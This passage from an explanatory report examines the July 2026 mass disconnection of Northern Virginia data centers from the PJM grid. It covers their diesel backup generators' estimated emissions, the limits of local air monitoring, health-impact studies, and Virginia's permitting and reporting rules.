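At each dip, batteries in the data centers took over the supply to the servers. The next step depends on the equipment, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a study of a similar event in 2024. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Ordinary battery systems return the servers to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a flywheel system that starts a diesel engine immediately, and staff usually have to reconnect those sites by hand. Other sites switch to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three in a minute, and stay on it until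 someone switches them back.

The July timings fit the counting scheme well. The log implies four voltage dips in the 21 seconds before the first 2,970 megawatts of load left the grid. PJM and Dominion have not confirmed this explanation, and Wharton describes the event only as a "likely" effect of how the sites respond to voltage changes.

The second wave of data centers disconnected, this time because the voltage was too high. Voltage tends to rise on power lines that suddenly carry much less power, and Dominion's capacitor banks, which support the voltage when demand is high, pushed it up further. Dominion's automatic equipment and operators switched off capacitors and switched on devices that lower the voltage.

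Power plants were producing far more electricity than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose from about 60 hertz to 60.092. PJM told plants to reduce output and brought the imbalance within its permitted range in nine minutes. McLaughlin (2026) reported that day in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that a company with sensors in homes had recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

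### Why the reported sizes differ

Early accounts put the lost demand at about 3 gigawatts. That was the figure from Ting, the sensor company, and POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* gives "more than 3 GW", from PJM figures that Reuters reported. Later reviews produced higher numbers:

| Measurement | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| First wave in Dominion's log | 2,970 |
| Fall in demand across PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 | 3,779 |
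| Fall in demand in Dominion's zone, from 17,448 to 13,579 | 3,869 |
| Both waves in Dominion's log added together | 4,069 |

The early figures are close to the size of the first wave alone, although they may just have been rough. PJM usually gives 3,800 megawatts, which is its own measurement of the fall in demand, rounded. The "nearly 3.9 GW" in its November announcement matches Dominion's measurement. The two waves probably add up to more than either figure because some sites had already returned to the grid when others left, or because Dominion estimated the waves separately.

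PJM's and Dominion's timestamps differ slightly. PJM recorded its lowest demand at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion logged the second wave. By then, PJM's demand had fallen 800 megawatts more than the first wave can explain, so Dominion's timestamp for the second wave is probably late. The discrepancy affects the order of events within a minute or so but hardly changes the emissions estimate.

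There is no official count of the sites. Smolaks (2026) reports "dozens" in *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes*. If the sites used an average of 25 to 38 megawatts each, as data centers did in two earlier events, 100 to 150 of them would account for the 3,800 megawatts. Carrying that load would take about 1,500 engines of 2.5 megawatts at full output, but 2,000 to 3,000 engines is more likely because data centers commonly run them at partial load.

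### How long the sites stayed on backup

Dominion preliminarily concluded that customers moved their load back to the grid "within 30 minutes". This is the best public evidence on how long the generators ran, but it describes grid demand rather than engine run time. A few sites could have stayed on diesel longer without standing out, because demand normally rises at that time of the morning. Engines also tend to idle for several minutes to cool after the load returns to the grid, though idling emits little NOx compared with powering a building.

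PJM restored balance in nine minutes by turning power plants down to match the lower demand. It could do this while every data center was still on its generators, so the nine minutes are a poor indication of how long the generators ran.

Data centers can also strain the grid when they reconnect. Smolaks points out that they recharge their batteries then, so their demand can jump above its earlier level.

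### Estimating the emissions

If generators carried all 3,800 megawatts for an hour, they would produce 3.8 million kilowatt-hours. At the Tier 2 limit of 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour for NOx and hydrocarbons combined, they would emit about 24 metric tons of these pollutants. They would also emit about 0.8 metric tons of soot and other particles at the Tier 2 limit for those.

The real rate was probably lower, for three reasons:

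- Batteries carried the servers while the engines started. One minute is a generous allowance.
- Some demand never reached an engine, because equipment such as cooling stopped or because the site went back to the grid after a dip. In 2024, 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts stayed off the grid. The same proportion in July 2026 would leave about 3,200 megawatts on generators.
- Some engines are cleaner. If 8,000 of every 9,000 are Tier 2, as Bolthouse said of Virginia's fleet, and the rest are Tier 4, the average limit is about 5.8 grams. This hardly matters in the first 15 minutes or so, when the catalysts may still be too cold to work.

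For comparison, traffic, aircraft, machinery, heating and power plants in Northern Virginia together emit roughly 50 metric tons of NOx on a normal summer day. That estimate could easily be off by a third.

| Time on generators | All 3,800 MW at the Tier 2 limit (metric tons) | After the three adjustments (metric tons) | Adjusted total compared with a normal day's NOx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 5 | 10% |
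| 30 minutes | 12 | 9 | 20% |
| 1 hour | 24 | 19 | 40% |
| 4 hours | 97 | 74 | 150% |

If the sites returned to grid power at a steady pace over half an hour, they ran on generators for 15 minutes on average and emitted about 5 metric tons. If most stayed on generators for the full half hour, they emitted about 9. The four-hour row would apply only if Dominion's finding were badly wrong.

Even the unadjusted column is not a strict maximum. At the full-load rate in VA2's permit, its figures would be almost 40% higher.

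The generators accounted for a modest share of a day's pollution, but at about 20 metric tons an hour, they would have emitted NOx roughly ten times as fast as all other sources in Northern Virginia combined. They ran early enough in the day to add to that afternoon's ozone.

VA2 alone may still have emitted more during its day on diesel, about 14 metric tons of NOx in the middle estimate. The length of time a data center spends on backup power can affect air quality more than the number of data centers that switch to it.

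### The smaller event of July 2024

The event NERC studied began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on another 230-kilovolt line. The line's breakers caused six dips in 82 seconds, almost exactly the same pattern as in 2026. About 1,500 megawatts of data center demand left the grid, most of it at the third dip. NERC attributes the loss mainly to the sites that counted dips.

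Data Center Dynamics reports that 60 data centers switched to backup power, all in Fairfax County. A Wall Street Journal report quoted by MishTalk gives about 70. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) describes another event of about 1,500 megawatts in Dominion's zone on 17 February 2025, involving roughly 40 data centers.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that left the grid | 1,500 MW | 3,800 MW |
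| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | 1,260 MW stayed off for hours | Within 30 minutes |

The 2024 event was less than half the size but may well have caused more pollution. Generators carrying 1,260 megawatts at the Tier 2 limit emit about 8 metric tons of NOx and hydrocarbons an hour, so they would have released about 16 tons in two hours. It is unclear why the sites returned to grid power so much faster in 2026. More staff may have been on site on a weekday morning, or operators may have improved their procedures after the earlier events.

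### Rules to keep data centers connected

Ride-through standards require a site to stay on the grid during brief disturbances. Dominion expected its customers to do this anyway. Baxtel reported that Ed Baine, Dominion's chief of utilities, said, "They didn't in this case." According to PJM, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, said data centers were "too sensitive" to voltage and were disconnecting too early.

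Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer who wrote the POWER Magazine commentary in a personal capacity, blames poor coordination. Data center designers chose settings that made sense for one building, without allowing for how utilities reconnect a faulted line. Savalia wants data centers to stop using schemes that keep them off the grid for hours, and utilities to publish their reconnection sequences. The argument is persuasive because five of the six dips in July came from Dominion's breakers trying to restore the line. Fewer attempts might also have kept some sites connected, but would risk leaving a line out of service after its fault had cleared.

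PJM was already under pressure to act. On 18 June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had raised concerns that PJM's rules lacked ride-through requirements for large customers. PJM (2026) filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November, for data centers and other computing sites of 50 megawatts or more. A September draft by PJM (2026) gives the detail, although the final filing may differ:

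| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | No time limit |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

Under the draft, a site may draw less power during a dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its demand before the dip within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The draft also bars sites from switching to generators just because they have counted a certain number of dips. If a site's equipment makes counting unavoidable, the site must stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The six dips on 22 July occurred within 81 seconds, and each probably lasted about a fifth of the shortest time in the table, so a compliant site would have had to stay connected.

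Batteries could still protect the servers during each dip. A site that is back on grid power within two seconds would not need its engines, which take longer to start. If all the data centers had followed such rules, the first wave would have been far smaller, and the high voltage that set off the second wave might never have occurred. But the draft does not forbid a site from starting its engines as a precaution. Some engines might still start, idle and stop after a dip, though they would emit much less than if they had powered the building.

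Riding through a disturbance lets it reach further into a data center. Savalia writes that some existing equipment cannot ride through disturbances and that some design changes would take years. One remedy Smolaks describes is to install enough battery capacity to protect the cooling and control systems as well as the servers.

Requiring data centers to ride through disturbances may not be enough to keep them on grid power. Dominion already requires large customers to withstand at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026). The July disturbance closely matched that description. Either many of the sites that switched to backup power were exempt from the requirement, perhaps because they were older, or they failed to meet it.

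PJM's proposal covers existing sites, but ERCOT in Texas exempts data centers that were operating by 14 November 2025. NERC does not expect to set minimum national ride-through requirements until 2027.

PJM wants its rules to take effect on 16 January 2027, if FERC approves them, and would give existing sites at least a year from then to comply. Most of the data centers that disconnected in July 2026 could therefore respond the same way to a similar line failure in summer 2027.

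## What air monitors and health studies show

Six state sensors and a regulatory monitor were measuring air quality around Ashburn and Sterling when data centers ran their generators in July 2026. The published readings do not show that generator exhaust raised pollution on any of those days, but they are too coarse to rule it out. Smoke, fireworks and traffic affected the same air, and the sensors best placed to distinguish diesel exhaust were unreliable that month.

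The health studies cover whole years rather than July. The estimate closest to actual use is that backup generators in Northern Virginia cause at least three premature deaths a year.

### The instruments near the data centers

Virginia DEQ began an EPA-funded monitoring project after residents raised concerns about data center generators and turbines. The agency's *Data Center Air Monitoring Project* describes seven sensors that DEQ moves around Loudoun County and then Prince William County. If the sensors detect elevated pollution, DEQ will bring in a mobile station with more accurate instruments and decide whether the area needs permanent ones.

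The sensors were due to move to Prince William in June, according to All Virginia News' *Report raises air-quality questions for Ashburn school ringed by 11 data centers* (2026). But DEQ still had six of them in Loudoun in early August, so those six were there for all the July events. They were at Broad Run High School, Farmwell Station Middle School, Sterling Middle School, Belfort Park Drive, the 1757 Golf Club and Dulles Airport.

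Each sensor measures carbon monoxide, PM2.5 and nitrogen dioxide (NO2), but not ozone or nitric oxide. Nitric oxide makes up most of the NOx in fresh diesel exhaust and turns into NO2 over several minutes as it reacts with ozone, so a sensor very close to an engine could miss most of the engine's NOx.

The regulatory monitor, also at Broad Run High School, measures NO2 and PM2.5 accurately enough for DEQ to judge compliance with federal limits. Winds in the area come mostly from the south or northwest, and DEQ considers Broad Run a good upwind site. The monitor is the best instrument in the area and is useful for measuring pollution already in the air before it reaches the data centers, but it is often upwind of their exhaust and so poorly placed to detect it.

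To link a rise in pollution to a generator, an analyst would want to see the rise downwind of the site but not upwind, and see it start and stop with the engines. DEQ has the sensor readings and wind records, and the data centers have the generators' running times. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these records for July.

### Readings on the days the generators ran

Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* (2026), dated 7 August, includes the agency's results for July. It charts hourly readings but comments on only two episodes that month, and it attributes neither to generators.

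**2–3 July.** PM2.5 rose around the holiday weekend, which DEQ attributed to fireworks. ACC9 ran its generators on the afternoon and evening of 3 July, mostly before dark, so hourly data might distinguish their emissions from fireworks smoke. However, DEQ discarded the regulatory monitor's PM2.5 data for 16 June to 14 July after the instrument failed a quality test. Ozone readings would not help much either, because heat increases ozone from every source of NOx, and ACC9 probably emitted around half a percent of the region's NOx that day if its catalysts worked.

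On 16–17 July, wildfire smoke from Canada and Minnesota caused a large spike in PM2.5 and a smaller one in carbon monoxide. Judging by the scale of DEQ's charts, the highest hourly PM2.5 reading was between 250 and 300 micrograms per cubic meter, and the highest daily average was around 170, nearly five times the federal daily standard. Any soot from VA2 would have been hard to detect amid that much smoke. The sensors also read too low in heavy smoke. When the Broad Run sensor showed 100 micrograms, the monitor beside it typically showed about 165. That error was probably larger than anything VA2 added at most of the sites.

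NO2 is a better marker for that day, since the smoke contained little of it and VA2's diesels emitted roughly 35 to 65 times as much NOx as PM2.5. DEQ's charts of hourly NO2 only go up to about 40 parts per billion (ppb), and the federal one-hour limit is 100. No sensor seems to have been in a dense plume from the site for an hour. But a plume can be only a few hundred yards wide a mile from its source, so it could easily have passed between or over the sensors.

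DEQ does not mention 22 July, but it is the most promising day to examine because the smoke episode was over and generators started across the whole area at once. Hourly averages would make any rise in pollution harder to detect. DEQ records times in standard time, so the grid disturbance at 7:56 a.m. falls at 6:56 in its data. If the generators ran for half an hour, four minutes of that run fell in one hourly average and 26 in the next, during the morning rush. The sensors can transmit in near real time, so DEQ may have more detailed readings that it could compare with the same half hour on 21 and 23 July.

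DEQ writes that the PM2.5 sensors agreed well apart from "some localized and short-term spikes", which it does not explain. Generator exhaust would most likely appear in those spikes, because exhaust from one site would raise readings at only one or two sensors, while smoke raises them at every sensor together. A passing truck or a barbecue could also cause the spikes.

### Why the July rise in NO2 is probably false

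The August analysis gives each site's average since its sensor started. The 2 July edition of Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* (2026) gives the same averages up to that date. Readers can use the two to calculate each site's average for the five weeks in between.

| Site | NO2 up to 2 July (ppb) | NO2 from 2 July to 7 August (ppb, calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Farmwell Station Middle School | 2.9 | 5.6 |
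| Broad Run High School, sensor | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Sterling Middle School | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 1757 Golf Club | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Belfort Park Drive | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Dulles Airport | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Broad Run High School, regulatory monitor | 3.8 | 2.5 |

The calculated figures could be off by about 0.4 ppb because DEQ rounds its averages. Even so, NO2 seems to have nearly doubled at Farmwell Station in the same weeks that generators ran nearby.

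The generators probably did not cause the increase in the sensor readings. At Broad Run, a sensor and a regulatory monitor sample the same air, yet the sensor's average rose by about two-thirds while the monitor's fell by a third. The sensor was almost certainly wrong, perhaps because heat or ozone interfered with it, and the sensors at Farmwell Station and Sterling may have had the same fault. The generators also ran too briefly to explain the increase. A one-day event would have to add nearly 100 ppb for the full 24 hours to raise a five-week average by 2.7 ppb.

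The Broad Run sensor measured NO2 poorly even before July, when its readings explained about 25% of the variation in the monitor's. By 7 August that had dropped to 17%. DEQ suggests that the sensors are less reliable at low concentrations. They track PM2.5 much better, explaining 84% of the variation, though the extreme smoke readings account for some of that agreement.

The PM2.5 results for Sterling Middle School, in the same suburb as VA2, are also easy to misread. The school had the highest average of any site, 11.3 micrograms, and was the only one where the 98th percentile of daily averages exceeded 35. But its sensor started on 18 June. With only 50 days of data, the 98th percentile is roughly the second-worst day, and the smoke lasted more than two days. Sensors that started in March or April recorded many more clean days, which dilute the effect of the smoke. Sterling also had the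 highest median, which a few smoky days hardly affect, so there may be a local source too, such as traffic, the turbines or the generators. The season could also explain the high median.

### What data centers emit in a normal year

The most detailed public study of emissions in a typical year is *Localized Air Pollution Impacts from Data Centers in Northern Virginia* (Pitt, Suen and Plisko, 2026), from Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU). It maps emissions from data centers in four counties and the cities within them, using DEQ's records of what each site is allowed to emit and what it reported emitting in 2023. Most of the reported figures were calculated from running hours or fuel use, not measured.

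The VCU News article *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions* gives the study's main results for 138 data centers, but it mistakenly calls nitrogen oxides (NOx) "nitrous oxide", which is a different gas.

| | NOx | Carbon monoxide | Particulate matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in emissions, 2015–2023 | 111% | 196% | 139% |
| Share of the region's point sources | 11% | 3% | 3% |
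| Share of point sources if every site reached its permit limit | 74% | 49% | 50% |

Point sources are fixed facilities such as power plants and factories, so these shares leave out cars and trucks. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit by the state legislature's review commission, compared the generators with all sources and estimated that they emitted less than 4% of Northern Virginia's NOx and 0.1% or less of its carbon monoxide and particulate matter. Both sets of figures can be right, so people can cite whichever makes the problem look larger or smaller.

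Emissions were about 4% to 7% of what the permits allowed, according to VCU News. Henrico Citizen's *Legislative report development of data centers could triple energy demands if unconstrained* cites a state audit that put 2023 emissions at 7% of the permitted amount, mostly from maintenance. Some sites already emit 30% or more of their limit.

VCU News also says that most data centers run their generators about 5% of the time, which is probably a mistake. That would be more than 430 hours a year for each generator, but a later analysis that VCU helped produce found that they ran for less than an hour a week on average. The 5% may instead be the share of permitted emissions.

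In the study's widely covered comparison with power plants, some neighborhoods near clusters of data centers already have at least as much "emissions exposure" as those near Dominion's gas-fired Possum Point plant. Pitt made a similar comparison to living next to a gas plant in WVTF's *Data center backup generators pose growing threat to air quality* (2026). The study's exposure measure appears to be based on tons emitted nearby, not on pollution in the air people breathe. It may understate the generators' effect on close neighbors because generator stacks are much shorter than a power plant's.

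### Where the 9,000 tons comes from

Critics of the generators often say they could emit 9,000 US tons (about 8,200 metric tons) of NOx a year in Northern Virginia. That figure is the worst case in the state audit, and Inside Climate News quotes it as about half of what all sources in the region typically emit.

The VCU study supports a combined limit of 9,000 tons for the generators. If the region normally emits about 18,000 tons and data centers added 9,000, they would account for a third of the new total, which matches VCU's worst case of 33%. At 4% to 7% of their limits, the generators would emit roughly 360 to 630 tons, or 2% to 3.5% of the region's normal total, which agrees with the audit's "less than 4%".

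The 9,000-ton figure is a sound total of what the permits allowed when the auditors counted, but it is neither a forecast nor a physical maximum. The 11 gigawatts of generators that Main counted would emit that much in just under five days if all of them ran at full output and emitted at the Tier 2 limit. At the same limit, generators supplying the 3,800 megawatts that left the grid on 22 July would take two weeks.

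A blackout lasting days is the most plausible way to get near that total. The auditors considered the generators a minor threat because they rarely run for long, but warned of temporary pollution in a prolonged regional outage, according to WHRO (2024). Most operators told the auditors that a site had no more than two minor outages in two years, nearly all lasting a few hours. At the Tier 2 limit, 3,800 megawatts of generators would emit about 580 metric tons of NOx and hydrocarbons in a day, more than ten times the region's normal NOx emissions. An annual total doesn't show this risk. In January, Main imagined the area's generators all starting on a hot day when wildfire smoke had already polluted the air. In July, the smoke and the widespread generator use came only five days apart.

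Permitted emissions have kept growing. Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs* reports that permits across Virginia allow nearly 13,000 tons of NOx and more than 650 tons of particulates. About three dozen sources in Sterling account for more than 3,000 tons of the NOx, according to Sierra Club's *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026).

The second survey also helps explain why permitted and actual emissions differ so much. Nearly all recent permits allow just under 100 tons, the level at which stricter rules would apply. Owners have good reason to request as high a limit as they can get below that level, whether or not they expect to emit that much.

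### Estimates of deaths and illness

The claim of "at least three premature deaths" a year comes from an analysis that VCU and the University of Washington did for the Washington Post. According to an excerpt from the Post's story on the blog beSpacific, the analysis used permits and companies' reported emissions through 2024 for 132 data centers in Northern Virginia. It found a health effect comparable to that of five power plants the size of Possum Point. Another 19 data centers have received approval since. The excerpt doesn't include an upper figure or the name of the health model, so it is unclear how cautious the "at least three" estimate is.

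Most estimates of this kind come from a model that spreads the emissions over surrounding counties and calculates how much they raise average PM2.5, including particles that form from NOx. The model then applies the increase in risk found in long-term health studies and multiplies by the population. The result is a statistical total over a large area, much of it from tiny increases in risk for millions of people, and it gives little information about the risk to a family living beside one data center.

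Sierra Club used COBRA, EPA's model of this type, and estimated as many as 177 deaths a year if every data center in Virginia reached its annual limit. Results in such models rise roughly in line with emissions, so at 4% to 7% of the limits the estimate would be about 7 to 12 deaths. That is higher than three, but it covers the whole state and includes permits issued since 2024, so the two estimates are reasonably close.

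A separate study by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and the California Institute of Technology estimated that Virginia's generators could trigger 14,000 episodes of asthma symptoms a year. These are bouts of coughing, wheezing or other symptoms, not new cases of asthma. The researchers assumed that the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. At 4% to 7%, the same method would give about 5,600 to 9,800 episodes. The study was in peer review when the Post reported on it.

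| Estimate | Sources covered | Emissions assumed | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post analysis | Generators at 132 Northern Virginia data centers | Reported by the companies | At least 3 deaths |
| Riverside and Caltech | Generators across Virginia | 10% of permit limits | 14,000 episodes of asthma symptoms |
| Sierra Club | Generators across Virginia | 100% of permit limits | Up to 177 deaths |
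| Study of VA2 | Turbines and generators at one site | 100% of permit limits | 3.4 to 6.5 deaths |

One site, VA2, could cause as many deaths as 132 data centers because the two estimates assume very different amounts of running time, and VA2's gas turbines run all year. Its permits allow more than 56 tons of soot, according to Slashdot's *Did Virginia Regulators Downplay Data Center Health Concerns?*. Generators across the state would release only 26 to 46 tons if they emit 4% to 7% of their 650 tons.

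There is little peer-reviewed research on the generators themselves. George Mason University's *Health implications of the rapid rise of data centers in Virginia* describes a 2026 paper in *Frontiers in Climate*, but that paper is an exploratory look at many possible harms, including noise and water use. The Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities* reports that a team led by Riverside researchers projected about 600,000 asthma cases and 1,300 deaths a year nationally by 2028. Those figures include the effects of pollution from the power plants that supply data centers, so they can't be used for backup generators alone.

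None of these studies covers July 2026, but the rates in the Post and Sierra Club estimates allow a rough calculation. VA2's run and the 22 July event together emitted perhaps 20 to 25 US tons of NOx, which corresponds to about 0.1 to 0.3 premature deaths, far too few to find in death records. The models use annual averages, so they don't capture how a single night of heavy pollution affects someone with asthma. The closest thing to health evidence from that month is the Sterling neighbor's report to WUSA9, repeated by Williams, that the fumes hurt his lungs.

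### Homes and schools

A third of Virginia's data centers stand within 500 feet of homes or schools, partly because of local planning decisions. JLARC found that some zoning rules did not treat data centers as industrial buildings, and that some officials approved exceptions allowing data centers next to sensitive places. The one-third figure counts sites rather than people or generators, so a building with five generators counts the same as a campus with a hundred.

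Pitt and colleagues at VCU found that the ten neighborhoods most affected by the emissions are all in Loudoun and Prince William counties. Within the region, exposure tends to be higher where incomes and education levels are lower and more people rent, but the researchers found no such link with race.

Schools have received more attention since 1 November, when NBC News reported on Discovery Elementary School in Ashburn. Eleven data centers with as many as 264 diesel generators are within half a mile of the school, according to All Virginia News. Discovery is an extreme case, but nearly 1,900 US public schools are within a mile of a data center, according to LA School Report's *Nearly 1,900 U.S. Public Schools Within a Mile of a Data Center*.

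Stephen Fong, a chemical engineer at VCU, told NBC that one generator at full capacity emits more pollution than 100 18-wheelers. This is plausible for NOx. A 2.5-megawatt engine at the Tier 2 limit emits 16 kilograms an hour, while a modern truck at full power and at its own emission limit emits about 0.1 kilograms. Sierra Club equates a generator of that size with seven trucks because it compares their power, not their exhaust.

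Estimating what the children breathe requires knowing how often the generators near the school run, as well as how many there are. None of the July events happened while school was in session, though routine generator tests continue all year. DEQ has not put a sensor at Discovery Elementary. Fong thinks the state should monitor the air there continuously, which would show parents when pollution rose. Tracing a spike to a particular data center would also require the generators' running times, which the companies do not publish.

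## Virginia's permits, emission standards and enforcement

Virginia controls data center generators mainly by capping each site's annual emissions and fuel use. Owners do not have to tell DEQ when an outage or a grid emergency starts their engines, so the agency has no running count of the generators in use. A state law that took effect on 1 July 2026 requires much cleaner engines, but only where the owner applied for a permit on or after that date.

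### What a permit limits

The kind of permit a site needs depends on how much it could emit. In Northern Virginia, a site that could emit 100 US tons (91 metric tons) of NOx a year is a "major" source, according to Virginia DEQ's *Emergency Generator Air Permit Guidelines* (2025). In most of the state the threshold is 250 US tons. Most data centers accept limits below the threshold and get a minor source permit instead.

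For a large site with Tier 2 engines, the annual cap can matter more than any limit on hours. DEQ assumes that an untreated Tier 2 engine emits 18 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center would emit 100 US tons in about 111 hours on its generators, or less than five days. With catalysts, the rate falls to 1.8 pounds, and the same site could run for about 46 days before reaching that total.

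The definition of a site also matters, because data centers are so close together. Under Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025), data centers with the same owner generally count as separate sources if their properties are at least a quarter of a mile apart, and as one source if they are less than an eighth of a mile apart. DEQ decides cases in between individually. One company could have two campuses a third of a mile apart, each with its own allowance of just under 100 US tons, even though the same neighbors breathe the exhaust from both.

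An emergency engine in Virginia may run for up to 500 hours a year in total, for all purposes, while federal rules set no limit on emergency hours. State guidelines also don't allow these engines to run for other work, such as testing switchgear. But Virginia is more lenient on demand response in a grid emergency, which it treats as emergency operation although federal rules do not. This helps explain how DEQ could call ACC9's engines "emergency" sets and still let them run for PJM.

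The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 344* (2025) relaxed part of this by directing DEQ to let "mission-critical" emergency generators run for up to 50 hours a year for non-emergency purposes, including switchgear tests and planned outages. It is unclear how many data center engines qualify.

DEQ's example schedule for routine testing allows each engine up to 33 hours a year, made up of a weekly 15-minute test and longer runs every three months, every year and every three years.

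### Which permits the public can comment on

Reportedly, 189 of Virginia's 197 data center permits allow emergency generator use without public review. That 189 is probably a count of minor source permits from a slightly different edition of Virginia DEQ's permit list. The 8 September edition has about 195 entries, all but eight of them minor source permits. The eight exceptions are two federal operating permits for major sources and six state operating permits from 2009 to 2011.

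The count of 189 seems sound, but the public may have had a say in some of those permits. Minor permits do not require public hearings, as Virginia Conservation Network points out, and Sierra Club describes the process in most states as a formality that is closed to comment. DEQ can still invite comments on a minor permit, and has indicated it will for a Google data center in Botetourt County. The count is of permits rather than sites, and some sites have several.

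Any public review covers the terms of the permit and takes place before the owner installs the engines. It gives neighbors no say over individual generator runs, so a major source permit would not have let people in Sterling object on the night VA2 switched to diesel.

In July 2026, EPA proposed to drop the federal requirement for public notice and comment on some minor permits, including those for data center generators, which could further reduce opportunities to comment. *Georgia Air Permits Draw Data Center Backlash* (Jones, 2026) describes the plan, based on reporting by Axios. It was still a proposal in late August, and a state could presumably keep stricter rules.

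### The exemption that DEQ dropped in 2023

DEQ has tried twice to let data centers use their generators in more circumstances. In early 2023 it proposed temporarily exempting data centers in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties from short-term emission limits, in case the transmission lines could not carry enough power.

According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *Virginia DEQ Revises Proposed Backup Generator Rule*, either of two PJM warnings short of a declared emergency would have triggered the exemption. One was the maximum generation alert, which PJM normally issues a day ahead, at level 1 of the emergency scale. Data centers could therefore have started their engines much earlier than under the Energy Department's July 2026 orders, which required PJM to be at or near level 3. The annual emissions caps would have stayed in place, and the exemption would have ended on 31 July 2023.

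Dozens of residents and groups opposed the plan at a hearing in February 2023, Royal Examiner reported. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, asked DEQ there to limit the plan to Loudoun, and DEQ did. Virginia DEQ estimated that the narrower plan still covered about 4,021 Tier 2 and 130 Tier 4 generators.

DEQ then canceled the proposal without ruling on it. DEQ explained in a press release, quoted in Bristow Beat's *DEQ Does Not Grant Approval for Data Centers to Run Diesel Generators*, that data centers, utilities and PJM were dealing with the grid problem among themselves. The BayNet, republishing the Chesapeake Bay Journal, reports that homeowners' associations had organized against the plan and that the industry itself eventually asked DEQ to withdraw it. The opposition probably contributed, but DEQ did not give it as the reason.

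### Running during planned outages

DEQ's second attempt succeeded in September 2025, when Mike Dowd, who directs the agency's air division, wrote a memo reversing its position on scheduled outages. Virginia allows emergency engines to run after "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable" events, and DEQ had long held that a scheduled outage could not qualify because the site knew about it in advance. Under the memo, a utility's planned outage may count as an emergency if the site hears about it no more than 14 days ahead and the outage is beyond the site's control.

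DEQ attached conditions, which Trinity Consultants' *VDEQ Proposes Guidance Document Clarifying When Emergency Generators Are Allowed to Operate* (2025) sets out from the proposed text:

- Within 24 hours of hearing about the outage, the site must send DEQ the utility's notice, a justification for using the generators, and a plan with the engines and expected duration.
- If the outage lasts more than a day, the site must report running hours and fuel use daily.
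- Within five business days of getting power back, it must report each generator's total hours and fuel.

The Data Center Coalition supported the change. Inside Climate News reported that utilities plan more than 100 transmission upgrades in Virginia, many of which will require them to disconnect customers temporarily. In response to the concern about pollution, DEQ pointed out that each site would still have to stay within its permitted emissions.

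Tyler Demetriou of the Southern Environmental Law Center objected that DEQ was trying to "shoehorn" planned outages into a definition they do not fit, and argued that the agency should instead have amended the regulation, which requires a full public process. Patrick Fanning of the Chesapeake Bay Foundation thought that sites should plan ahead for an outage instead of treating it as an emergency. The Piedmont Environmental Council warned in *Virginia Department of Environmental Quality Should Not Loosen Rules* (2025) that generators might run for days or weeks during construction, and that the wind could carry their exhaust over Washington and as far as Baltimore. Fairfax County EQAC, an environmental advisory council, wanted Tier 4 generators wherever possible.

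The critics have a point about the 14 days, because the test depends on when a utility tells the customer about work on a line, and it may have scheduled that work months ahead. Late notice could make routine construction count as an emergency. DEQ has some protection against this because it weighs all the circumstances and can reject a site's justification, according to National Law Review's *What Data Center Developers Need to Know* (2025).

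The proposed guidance drew 411 comments. It took effect on 3 January 2026 as Virginia DEQ's *Sudden and Reasonably Unforeseeable Events in the Context of Planned Electric Outages* (2026), shortly before Abigail Spanberger became governor. None of the known generator runs in July resulted from a planned outage, so the guidance did not apply to them.

The rules may change again. Levi and the head of the State Corporation Commission, which regulates Virginia's utilities, agreed in 2026 to set up a work group on customers whose power supply can be interrupted that will also examine the rules on backup generation. News From The States reported that the Piedmont Environmental Council was worried about greater use of diesel to relieve the grid.

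### No duty to report a run

The guidance on planned outages made the notification requirements inconsistent. A site that runs its generators because a utility is replacing a line must tell DEQ beforehand and report its fuel use afterwards, but it has no general duty to notify the agency when it runs them because of a blackout or at PJM's request.

Winter Storm Fern led to the first backup generation order for PJM in January 2026. "We do not currently have information on the number of diesel generators that ran," DEQ spokesperson Irina Calos said in Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. She said sites do not have to give notice when they run generators, whether in a declared power emergency or for another reason. The same rule applied in July.

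DEQ could reconstruct what happened on 3, 16 or 22 July by asking enough companies for the records that permits such as VA2's require, but it would have to know which companies to ask. It also could not warn neighbors while the engines were running. Its general records would be of limited help. In September 2025 DEQ told the Chesapeake Bay Journal that it had permitted 5,447 data center generators in Loudoun, totaling more than 13.6 gigawatts, but that its database did not sort them by fuel or emissions.

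A notice requirement would not be hard to write. Virginia DEQ's draft order for the exemption it proposed in 2023 would have required data centers to notify the agency within three hours of shutting down their generators, and then calculate their emissions. Oregon, which is outside the area of the July orders, requires owners to submit Oregon DEQ's *Emergency Engine Operation Notification* (2023) within 30 days of an emergency run.

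### Delegate McAuliff's bill

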